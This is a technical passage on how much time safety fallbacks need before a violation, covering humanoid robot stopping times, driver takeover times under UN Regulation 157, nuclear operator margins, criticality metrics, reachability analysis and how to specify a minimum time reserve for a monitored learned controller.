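Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 s. That matches the sum of the longest times if the radio link takes 39 ms, but the system allows up to 192 ms of silence before it stops the robot, which brings the total to 1.27 s. At walking speed, the extra 0.15 s adds 0.24 m to the distance that ISO 13855 requires between the light curtain and the robot. The higher total fits the tests better. The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand every time, after 0.5 to 1.3 s.

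The robot's stopping movement takes up 1 s of the 1.27 s, so faster electronics would save little. Braking harder could make the robot fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on when in its stride the command arrives. The measured maximum of 1 s is safe to use for calculating the distance only if the tests included the point in the stride where stopping takes longest.

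Certification is harder still because no one has established a failure rate for the humanoid's balancing policy. In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, two monitored switches cut the power, with a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid relies on its balancing policy instead of those switches. The computer that receives the stop command is not safety-rated either, so the 192 ms timeout also depends on uncertified equipment.

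Ding and colleagues cite a monitor that might reduce the risk. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a G1 could stop safely if a stop were triggered now. A safe stop brings the robot to a set standing pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving too far. If the estimate is too low, the monitor is meant to trigger the stop before the robot enters a state from which it cannot stop safely.

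The training data came from recordings of the robot at work, with a stop simulated from many moments in each recording. The simulations were concentrated on the kinds of moments that the network had predicted badly. Trained on 7,339 of these stops, the network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe moments, compared with 89.2% when trained on 12,564 evenly spaced ones. In most of the unsafe cases, the upper body hit something while the legs stood still, because the stopping policy takes no account of nearby objects. The results therefore concern collisions during a stop more than falls.

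| Test | Unsafe moments recognised | False alarms among safe moments |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, balanced setting | 94.1% | 6.4% |
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Five new runs of the real robot | 94.1% | 30.0% |

Recognising more than 99% of unsafe moments does not show that the monitor satisfies SIL 2, the second of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, although Sun and colleagues argue that it does. The figure comes from simulations of one task, at a setting that would stop the robot in more than a third of safe moments, and SIL 2 also requires evidence about hardware failures and the development process. When the simulated floor had more grip than in training, recognition of unsafe moments fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped where it would otherwise have slid a little.

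Even for an immediate stop, the monitor would have to predict whether stopping will still be safe when the command takes effect. In the Siemens cell, up to 0.27 s can pass between a person crossing the light curtain and the robot starting to stop. A robot that could have stopped safely when the person entered may be reaching into the conveyor by then.

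## When the fallback is a person

In the braking example, the brakes had to take effect within 1.33 s. In experiments, drivers take 2.72 s on average to touch the brake or turn the wheel after an automated car asks them to take over. A driver who took that long would start braking 5.6 m from the obstacle and hit it at 18 m/s (66 km/h).

A person has to notice the warning, understand the situation, decide what to do and reach the right control. This takes seconds in a car and can take many minutes in a power station, and the time varies widely from person to person.

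### How long drivers take

The 2.72 s average takeover time comes from 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators, that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the event on the road that calls for action, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 s. Drivers in the slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

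Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. They took 2.25 s on average in urgent situations, typically with a collision no more than 8 s away, and 3.95 s when there was no foreseeable collision or it was at least 15 s away. Drivers holding a phone or other device averaged 3.61 s, against 2.54 s for those with free hands. Drivers were also about 1 s faster at their second takeover in an experiment than at their first, so an owner who has not had to take over in months may respond more like a beginner.

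Averages from real cars can be much shorter. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculate an average of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were presumably test drivers watching the road. At the other extreme, for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph, with no emergency and sometimes with a newspaper to read. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to take control, according to Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017). At 70 mph, a car travels 59 m in 1.9 s and 804 m in 25.7 s.

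Drivers who have responded to a takeover request may still need several seconds to regain control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed 540 takeovers and found that drivers needed 3.1 s on average to press the takeover button and another 3.9 s to regain control. The time to regain control varied far more than the time to press the button, from almost nothing to 21.2 s. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering and moderately more crashes, perhaps because emergencies cause both fast takeovers and poor ones.

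### Planning for the mean

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, which pulls the mean above the median. In the studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a common model for such data. Its spread σ follows from that ratio:

σ = √(2 ln 1.123) = 0.48

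median = 2.72 / 1.123 = 2.42 s

share of drivers too late = 1 − Φ(ln(B / 2.42) / 0.48)

Here B is the time allowed in seconds, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table also applies the model to a slower group from the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who were reading and had no urgent reason to respond. They averaged 4.33 s, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s.

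| Time allowed | Too late: average experiment | Too late: older drivers, reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 40% | 83% |
| 4 s | 15% | 50% |
| 7 s | 1.4% | 8% |
| 10 s | 0.16% | 1.2% |
| 15 s | 0.008% | 0.06% |

If a designer allows only the mean takeover time, two drivers in five will not have enough time. In the average experiment, covering 95% of drivers takes 5.3 s and covering 99% takes 7.4 s, nearly three times the mean. A requirement should therefore specify a percentile and the group of drivers it applies to.

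Even these figures cover only the time until a driver first touches a control. Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 s in total. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers needed at least 4 s after taking over to keep collisions below a chosen rate. That leaves 3 s for the takeover, and 33% of drivers in the average experiment would take longer than that. With 10 s in total, 6 s would be left, and 3% would take longer.

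The bottom rows of the table are probably too optimistic. The experiments usually left out participants who never responded, and a lognormal curve fitted to ordinary responses is a poor model of a driver who is asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that such extreme cases may cause accidents, and that their averages cannot establish a generally safe time budget.

Liang and colleagues propose adapting the budget to the situation by adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. In the studies they compared, the suggested budgets ranged from 5 to 15 s and left an average buffer of 6 s after a typical takeover. If the prediction is an average, the buffer has to cover the extra time slow drivers need as well as the manoeuvre.

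### The timetable in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, contains the main international rules for handing a car back to its driver. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

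When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand.

| Time after the demand starts | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and keep driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warning and, if the car is moving, include one that the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

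The minimum risk manoeuvre stops the car, normally with braking of no more than 4 m/s². For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), a car that holds its speed for 10 s and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 361 + 163 = 524 m. The demand must therefore come at least 10 + 36.1/(2 × 4) = 14.5 s before the car would reach the event if it kept its speed.

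For an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a truck, the demand comes on detection, and the system has to deal with any immediate danger itself. The rule for a slower car that cuts in ahead shows how quickly. If the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to contact exceeds

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s

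where v is the difference in speed in m/s. This is the braking formula from the earlier example, with a reaction time of 0.35 s. The same regulation gives the driver at least 10 s.

An annex also describes a model driver as guidance on which collisions the system should be able to prevent. This driver takes 0.4 s to perceive a risk and 0.75 s more to start braking, and reaches full braking of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) after another 0.6 s. The 1.15 s before braking is the delay for an attentive person who is already driving. Only about 6% of people taking over from automation would respond that fast, based on the lognormal curve above.

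The system must also check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement. If a driver falls asleep just after the system detects both signs, up to 30 s can pass before it must treat the driver as unavailable. It may then warn for 15 s before it issues a transition demand, and it waits at least 10 s more before it begins to stop the car. A car at 130 km/h travels 2 km in those 55 s, so the delay is tolerable only because the system can still drive.

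Under the regulation, the minimum risk manoeuvre may start immediately after a severe failure of the car or the lane-keeping system. The system may then be unable to meet all the regulation's requirements, but it must still aim to make a safe handover possible.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever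 global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). So a manufacturer that relies on a "fallback user", the rules' term for a person who may have to take over, would have to justify how much time that person gets.

Draft guidance on the new rules also mentions remote operators. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, some systems may hand control to the fallback user when, for example, a police officer directs traffic, and manufacturers may also use remote intervention. A remote operator has to understand the scene through the vehicle's sensors, which matters much more than the network delay, at least on a good connection.

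In May 2026, the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* still gave Regulation 157 as the basis for approving automated lane keeping.

### Time margins in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide whether people can act in time. After a fire, operators may have to leave the control room and work valves or switches by hand to bring the reactor to safe shutdown. In 2007, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published criteria for judging plans that rely on these actions in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852).

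The time available runs from the cue for an action until harm would occur if nobody acted. The maximum equipment response time proposed for process plants also starts when there is something to respond to. The time required has two parts. Diagnosis time covers examining the evidence and deciding to act. Implementation time covers fetching equipment, walking to the place, doing the task and checking that it worked.

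The NRC distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. An action is feasible even if a crew completes it within the available time in only one attempt out of three. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. Reliability requires extra time because a drill leaves out much of what happens in a fire. In a drill at a running reactor, the operator may only be able to pretend to turn a valve. In a fire, the operator may meet smoke, a locked door or a stiff handwheel, or start from the far side of the plant.

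Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* sets out the quantities in a later form of the comparison. Expressed as a difference, the margin is:

time margin = (time window − delay until the cue) − (median response time + manipulation time)

Suppose operators have 45 minutes from reactor shutdown until damage begins, and the cue appears after 5 minutes, leaving 40 minutes to respond. If the median crew takes 8 minutes to diagnose the problem and the work takes 12, the margin is 40 − 20 = 20 minutes. A crew that takes twice as long to diagnose the problem and loses 6 minutes to a locked door still finishes 6 minutes before damage begins. Because half of all crews are slower than the median, a plan with no margin would fail about half the time even if nothing else went wrong.

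The NRC expects a short analysis when the task is simple and operators have several hours. When the task is complicated and they have tens of minutes at most, it acknowledges that its pass-or-fail criteria may not settle the matter. Later guidance from the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute uses estimates of the probability of human error instead, and still includes checks of feasibility and timing. A separate US standard, ANS-58.8, gives designers criteria for the time operators need for safety-related actions. Its purpose, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, is to keep these times within the range of response times that evidence supports.

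### Can a person prevent the violation?

The case against relying on a person to respond within a few seconds is strong. Most drivers will not respond within 1.33 s, whatever the warning sound, and the slowest take several times longer. Some cars give drivers even less than 1.33 s. In the road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car issued its takeover request 0.56 s on average before it left its lane, and another did so 0.47 s before. A driver who waited for either request would almost certainly respond too late.

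Defenders of human fallbacks can reply that these cars warn too late. If the request comes 15 s ahead and the car can stop by itself, a driver who needs 20 s causes an unnecessary stop instead of a collision. Regulation 157 takes this approach, and the evidence on takeover times supports it. But the automatic stop then prevents the violation, and the driver mainly prevents unnecessary stops on the motorway, which carry their own risk. In an aircraft, the automation would have to keep flying safely until the pilot had taken over.

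Warning earlier also has limits. Liang and colleagues point out that drivers may take a very early takeover request for a false alarm. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* reports that drivers took over faster when the two stages were 5 or 7 s apart than when they were 3 or 9 s apart.

A learned controller can issue an early request only if it detects that it needs help, which is the harder problem. The car can predict a motorway exit, but a network that misses a pedestrian may give no warning. In the earlier night-time example, the radar detected the pedestrian with only 0.83 s left to start braking. Designers should rely on a person only where the available time covers a high percentile of response times plus the manoeuvre that follows, and should use an automatic fallback for shorter deadlines.

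## How to define the time remaining before a violation

The 1.33 s in the braking example is easy to calculate because the obstacle stands still and the car holds its speed. When the obstacle can move or the car can change speed, there are several ways to define the time remaining, and their results can differ by seconds.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 25 m between them, and the rear car's learned controller wrongly starts to accelerate at 2 m/s². The fallback can brake at 6 m/s². The car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², as in the earlier following-distance example.

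| Quantity | Assumed behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | Both cars hold their present speeds | Infinite |
| Time to violation under the current controller | The learned controller keeps accelerating and the car ahead holds its speed | 5.0 s |
| Time to violation under the worst disturbance | The learned controller keeps accelerating and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² | 2.24 s |
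| Time left to act | As in the row above, until the fallback brakes at 6 m/s² | 0.61 s |

Suppose a car is 25 m behind another, travelling at the same speed but accelerating at 2 m/s². The time-to-collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is infinite because the closing speed is still zero. The time to violation takes account of the acceleration, which closes the gap in 5 s (½ × 2 × 5² = 25 m). It also depends on disturbances, which are anything outside the controller's commands that affects the outcome, such as wind, ice or another driver. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by ½ × (2 + 8) × t² and is gone after 2.24 s. The time left to act is shorter still because the fallback needs room to brake. Subtracting a reaction time of 0.6 s leaves a time reserve of less than 0.01 s.

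The time left to act and the time to violation are comparable only if both are calculated under the same assumptions. In that case, the time left to act can never exceed the time to violation. If the car ahead holds its speed, the time left to act is 4.33 s, which is longer than the worst-case time to violation because the two times are based on different assumptions.

### Time-to-collision and related metrics

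Traffic researchers have used time-to-collision since the 1970s. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) defines it as the shortest time until two road users meet according to a chosen model of their motion, or infinity if the model predicts no meeting. Assuming constant speeds, it works well when a car closes on a slower one in its lane, but it often fails at junctions. If the model treats two crossing vehicles as points, it will almost never put both at the same place at the same moment, so time-to-collision is infinite even for a near miss.

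Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested several metrics on simulated accident scenes. Time-to-collision found only 3% of the critical pedestrians, though 99% of its warnings were correct. The RSS distance rule found 28%, and 61% of its warnings were correct. Time-to-collision may have missed so many partly because one of the study's two labelling methods counts any pedestrian who could walk into the car's path as critical, whatever their current heading. A metric that projects current motion in a straight line will miss most of these people.

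Worst-time-to-collision is the shortest time in which two road users could collide, given every path that either could take. It is therefore based on the worst-case behavior of the learned controller as well as that of the other driver.

Time-to-manoeuvre is closer to the time left to act. It is the latest moment before the predicted collision at which a given manoeuvre would still avoid it, or minus infinity if the manoeuvre is already too late. Its versions include time-to-brake and time-to-steer. Time-to-react is the largest value among the available manoeuvres:

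time-to-react = max(time-to-brake, time-to-steer, …)

In the original example, with a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead, time-to-brake is 1.33 s. Suppose the car could instead clear the obstacle by moving 2 m sideways, with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². That takes √(2 × 2/5) = 0.89 s, so time-to-steer and time-to-react are both 3 − 0.89 = 2.11 s.

Time-to-brake equals the time left to act if the fallback is to brake and the predicted motion is correct. Time-to-react can overstate the time left, because the fallback may be unable to steer. Both metrics also cover only collisions between two road users. When the swerving car has moved 2 m sideways, it is still travelling sideways at 4.5 m/s and needs another 2 m to straighten out, so the manoeuvre avoids the obstacle but may take the car off the road.

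### Recoverable states

A general definition of the time remaining must cover what happens after the fallback avoids the first danger. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) call a state **recoverable** if the fallback, starting from it, keeps every future state both safe and recoverable. A state here means all the quantities that determine what happens next, such as position, speed and heading. The time remaining is then how long the system can run under the learned controller before it leaves the set of recoverable states.

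A computer can't simulate the fallback forever. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to simulate until the system enters a smaller set of states where the fallback is known to be able to keep it. For the car, this could be standstill in a safe place. A simulation that ends before then can miss a collision. If the fallback starts braking 30 m from the obstacle, the car travels only 28 m in a 2 s simulation, so the simulation shows no collision. But the car is still moving at 8 m/s and can't stop in the remaining 2 m.

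Recoverability can also be lost and then regained. Suppose a car's fallback is to move onto the hard shoulder, and the car is about to overtake a lorry in the lane between it and the shoulder. The lorry is 15 m long, and the car is 5 m long and 5 m/s faster, so they are side by side for 4 s. The fallback would cause a collision during those 4 s but works before and after them.

Some methods look for the latest moment at which switching to the fallback would work, even if switching at some earlier moment would fail. In a simulated motorway test by Kim, Menon and colleagues, one such method left the main controller in charge throughout, compared with 67.5% of the time for a method that checked only whether an almost immediate switch would work. This gain depends on the main controller behaving as predicted until the fallback becomes possible again. For an untrusted learned controller, the time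 left to act should therefore end when the system *first* leaves the recoverable set, which in the overtaking example is when the car draws level with the lorry.

### Computing the boundary

Reachability analysis calculates which states a system can get to, or which states can lead to a violation. Forward analysis finds all the states that the learned controller and the disturbances could produce over the next few seconds. The worst-case time to violation is the first moment that set touches the safety limit. Exact sets are often extremely difficult or impossible to compute, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), so engineers use approximations. If an approximation is too large, the calculated time is too short, which is the safer error.

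Working backwards from the limit gives the **backward reachable tube**, the set of states from which the worst disturbance can force a violation within a given time, whatever the controller does. The calculation treats control as a game between the controller and the disturbance. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the rule for a system that moves in discrete steps:

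V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max over commands of min over disturbances of V(next state, k + 1) }

ℓ(x) is the margin between state x and the limit, and it is zero or negative once a violation has happened. V equals ℓ at the final step. The calculation then works backward one step at a time, using the best command against the worst disturbance at each step. The resulting V is the smallest margin the system would reach from each state. A state belongs to the tube if its V is zero or negative.

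For a car at 20 m/s that can only brake, the tube shows how close a stationary obstacle must be for a collision within a given time horizon to be unavoidable. This distance is 17 m for a horizon of 1 s, 28 m for 2 s, and 33.3 m for 3.33 s, the time the car needs to stop. It stays at 33.3 m for longer horizons. Under the learned controller, the car goes from 60 m to the 33.3 m boundary in 1.33 s, which agrees with the earlier formula.

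Once looking further ahead no longer enlarges the tube, the states outside it form the largest set that any controller could keep safe. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes this set as control-invariant, meaning some choice of commands can always keep the system inside it. The actual fallback may not choose those commands, so to find the states from which it can recover, engineers replace the best command in the rule with the one the fallback would give.

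### The cost of more state variables

The usual method stores V on a grid, and each additional state variable multiplies the number of grid cells by the number of points per variable. The table assumes 51 points per variable and 4 bytes per cell.

| State variables | Grid cells | Memory for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,601 | 10 kB |
| 3 | 132,651 | 0.5 MB |
| 4 | 6.8 million | 27 MB |
| 6 | 17.6 billion | 70 GB |
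| 8 | 46 trillion | 183 TB |

The vehicle model in the motorway test has eight state variables. Grid methods generally handle at most five or six, according to the 2026 dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. Engineers have therefore usually computed the tube in advance and stored it.

A stored tube can be wrong when conditions change. On the slippery road in the braking example, a collision becomes unavoidable at 50 m instead of 33.3 m. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a calculation fast enough to repeat while a machine is running. On a workstation GPU, a problem with four state variables took 16 ms with 31 points per variable and 0.22 s with 51. The finer grid took longer because it has seven times as many cells and also needs shorter time steps.

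The coarse grid is fast enough for many control loops, but it may not be precise enough. If 31 points span 100 m, they are 3.3 m apart. A car at 20 m/s travels that far in 0.17 s, so a one-cell error would equal almost a quarter of the 0.73 s reserve in the braking example.

For larger systems, a neural network can approximate V without a grid. Feng and colleagues trained networks on problems with up to 80 state variables, working backwards from the final time in short intervals. During training, they penalised the network more heavily for classifying an unsafe state as safe than for the opposite error. That should make dangerous errors less common, but it does not rule them out. A grid method has strong mathematical guarantees about its error, whereas the network is another learned component that engineers have to test.

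### How the assumptions change the answer

Adding a fallback can lengthen the time left to act even if a vehicle's position and speed stay the same. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) proves a version of this for drones, showing that a fallback that can perform an extra manoeuvre before its usual recovery has a strictly larger safe set than the usual recovery alone. A specification that gives a time left to act should therefore name the fallback it assumes.

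The more freedom an analysis gives to other road users, whose movements it treats as disturbances, the less time remains before a violation. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) points out that over long periods, the area these road users could reach becomes unrealistically large. Developers often limit this area by assuming that others obey traffic laws, but the analysis then guarantees only that the car would not be at fault in a collision, not that it will avoid one.

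The learned controller's future commands are also uncertain, and two studies of cyberattacks offer a way to deal with this. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) assumes that an attacker may control the software and give any command the hardware allows, so the machine has to restart its software before the attacker could put it beyond recovery. *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (2018) calculates how long the machine can run before any sequence of commands could take it out of the safety controller's set.

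The same worst-case assumption makes sense for a learned controller whose behaviour nobody can predict. In the braking example, the car has 1.33 s left to act if the controller holds its speed, but only 0.95 s if it might accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Capping the acceleration at 1 m/s² raises the worst-case time to 1.11 s. According to the 2018 study, tighter limits on commands leave more time to act but reduce normal performance.

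A simpler calculation can give a safe estimate. Let h be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, so that h starts at 26.7 m. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², h falls at a rate of v × (1 + 2/6). The speed stays below 22 m/s for the next second, so h falls at no more than 29.3 m/s and stays positive for at least 26.7/29.3 = 0.91 s, slightly less than the exact 0.95 s.

*EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to a car that saves energy by running its neural network on a roadside computer. A small lookup table converts the value of a barrier function, which measures how safe the current state is, into a guaranteed time until the car becomes unsafe. If no answer arrives within that time, the car runs the network itself. In simulation, the system prevented all collisions with obstacles and cut the energy used for the network by 24% to 54%. The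 guaranteed time assumes that the car keeps applying its last command while it waits. For a learned controller that keeps issuing new commands, the guaranteed time would have to hold for all of them.

### Time robustness

Engineers can write timing requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot must reach zone A between steps 10 and 14". **Time robustness** is how far a signal, meaning a record or prediction of the system's behaviour, can shift in time and still meet its specification. For a simple condition that is true now, the forward version is how long it stays true:

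θ⁺ = the largest τ for which the condition holds from now until τ later

A backward version measures how long the condition has already been true. When requirements are combined, "and" takes the smaller of their values and "or" takes the larger. The names differ between papers. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues call θ⁺ the left time robustness in *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023), while Buyukkocak and Aksaray call it the right time robustness in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022).

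Rodionova and colleagues define a combined time robustness, which allows some events to come early while others come late. Suppose a pedestrian is due to leave a crossing 1.5 s before a car enters it. The combined time robustness is 0.75 s, because the pedestrian could be almost 0.75 s late and the car almost 0.75 s early without the two meeting. In one of their simulations, a robot had to visit two zones at set times. A plan optimised in both directions could run up to 4 steps early or late. A plan optimised in only one direction could shift by 10 steps that way but had no combined robustness.

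Forward time robustness does not establish whether a fallback would work. In the braking example, the condition "no contact" has a forward time robustness of 3 s under the learned controller, which is the time to violation. If the fallback brakes after 0.6 s, the car stops short of the obstacle and the condition stays true forever, so its forward time robustness is infinite. Yet the car would have hit the obstacle if the brakes had taken effect 0.8 s later. Forward time robustness misses this because it shifts the whole recorded manoeuvre in time without changing it, whereas a late brake command makes the car travel further before it slows down.

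### When no violation is in sight

A monitor should check whether the system can still recover, as well as whether a violation is predicted, because a system can drift slowly into a state it can't recover from. For example, a drone with 20 minutes of battery life flies downwind at 10 m/s, and its fallback is to fly home against the wind at 5 m/s. After 6 minutes and 40 seconds, it is 4 km away and needs all its remaining battery to return. If it continues for another 20 seconds, it needs 14 minutes to get home but has only 13 minutes of battery left.

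The time to violation is then 13 minutes, but there is no time left to act. A monitor that warns 5 minutes before the battery is empty would not warn for another 8 minutes, when the drone would need half an hour to get home. If the drone can also land safely in a nearby field, it may still be recoverable.

Definitions based on a planned path can miss such cases. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) defines "time-to-comply" as the last step before a predicted violation at which a car could still switch to a path that obeys the rules. If the planned path contains no violation, both the time to violation and the time-to-comply are infinite. This suits the paper's purpose of repairing plans that break traffic rules, but as a measure of the time left to act, it would give the drone an infinite time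 whenever its plan ended before its battery ran out.

A violation may also never occur. A learned controller could drive perfectly after the backup brakes have failed. Stopping the car would then count as a false alarm, but if the car keeps going, nothing can correct the controller's next mistake.

### When braking fails but steering works

Now suppose the car is 32 m from the stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. It needs 33.3 m to stop, so time-to-brake is minus infinity. Even if the brakes took effect at once, the car would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. At its current speed, the car would reach the obstacle in 1.6 s. The swerve takes 0.89 s, which leaves 0.71 s to start steering. With a reaction time of 0.6 s, the reserve is 0.11 s.

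The state is recoverable if the fallback can steer and there are 4 m of clear road to the side, and unrecoverable otherwise. Checking the next lane may also delay the steering. If that adds 0.2 s to the reaction time, the reserve becomes −0.09 s. A design with several manoeuvres should therefore subtract each manoeuvre's own reaction time before choosing the best:

time reserve = max over manoeuvres of (time-to-manoeuvre − reaction time for that manoeuvre)

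At 60 m, for example, steering has a longer time-to-manoeuvre than braking, 2.11 s compared with 1.33 s. But if it took 1.5 s to begin steering and 0.6 s to begin braking, braking would have the larger reserve, 0.73 s compared with 0.61 s.

### Counting the manoeuvre once

In the original example, the car stops 3.93 s after the call for intervention, which is longer than the 3 s time to violation. It still does not hit the obstacle, because braking uses only 1.67 s of those 3 s. A designer can subtract this 1.67 s from the time available or add it to the response time.

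| Where the braking counts | Time available | Response | Apparent reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the time available | 1.33 s | 0.60 s | 0.73 s |
| In the response | 3.00 s | 2.27 s | 0.73 s |
| In both | 1.33 s | 2.27 s | −0.93 s |
| In neither | 3.00 s | 0.60 s | 2.40 s |

Counting the braking in both places gives a reserve of −0.93 s, which would lead us to reject a safe design. Comparing the full 3.93 s with the 3 s gives the same result, because the braking lasts exactly twice the 1.67 s that it subtracts from the reserve. Leaving the braking out of both is far more dangerous, because a monitor that used up the apparent reserve of 2.40 s would apply the brakes at the moment of impact, at 20 m/s.

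Both mistakes are possible under ISO 26262. Suppose a fault makes the car hold its speed, contact is the hazardous event and standstill is the safe state. The fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) is 3 s and the fault handling time interval is 3.93 s, so the design fails even though the car stops before contact. If the designer instead treats controlled braking as emergency operation, the handling interval ends after 0.6 s and the design passes. But a design that took 2.9 s to start braking would also pass, even though braking must start within 1.33 s to avoid contact.

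The formula for light curtains correctly includes the machine's whole stopping time in the response time, because the person does not slow down while the machine stops.

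## How to specify and enforce a minimum time margin

The methods above give the time left to act in a particular state. A requirement also has to fix the least time that must remain, and what happens at that limit:

*In every state within the stated operating conditions, the time left to act must be at least the reaction-time bound plus a reserve. Otherwise the fallback takes over.*

With R for the reaction-time bound and m for the reserve:

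time left to act ≥ R + m

The time reserve therefore never falls below m while the learned controller is in charge.

### Filling in the parts

Nobody can test the requirement until engineers have specified each part. The table does this for the braking example.

| Part | Braking example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | No contact with a stationary obstacle in the lane | Hazard analysis |
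| Fallback | Straight-line braking at 6 m/s² or more until the car stands still | Brake tests with worn tyres and a full load |
| Operating conditions | Dry road, speed at most 20 m/s, monitor detects obstacles from 60 m | Tests of the speed limiter and the monitor's sensor |
| Reaction-time bound R | 0.6 s | Sum of the longest delays, with measurements as a check |
| Reserve m | 0.2 s | List of the errors it has to cover |
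| Takeover point | 0.8 s left to act | Test drives in which the learned controller never brakes |

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to stop, so it has 0.8 s left to act when it is 33.3 + 0.8 × 20 = 49.3 m from the obstacle. If the monitor commands braking at that distance, the car stops 4 m short of the obstacle. If an obstacle appears at 60 m, the learned controller has 0.53 s to start braking before the monitor intervenes.

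Below 20 m/s, the learned controller could still speed up during the reaction time. Taking over at 49.3 m regardless of speed would be safe, but it would stop a slow car far too early.

The test drives should record where the car stops as well as whether it hits anything. A car that stops 1 m short has stayed within the safety limit but used 3 m of the 4 m reserve, and engineers should find out why.

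The requirement gives no protection outside its operating conditions. On a slippery road with braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, so a takeover at 49.3 m comes too late even with an instant reaction. The monitor must therefore detect when the car is leaving those conditions and respond while the fallback still works. If the car can't measure grip, the designer has to assume the lowest grip the car may meet. With braking at 4 m/s² and obstacles visible from 60 m, the same R and m allow a top speed of 18.9 m/s.

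### A fixed or a proportional reserve

If engineers know the maximum size of an error, they should include it in the calculation, for example by subtracting the maximum distance error from the measured distance. The reserve covers whatever the bounds leave out. It can be a fixed time or a share of the reaction-time bound. The table compares a fixed reserve of 0.2 s with a reserve of one third of R.

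| System | R | Fixed reserve | Proportional reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small robot that stops quickly | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.03 s |
| Car in the braking example | 0.6 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Plant with a large valve | 30 s | 0.2 s | 10 s |

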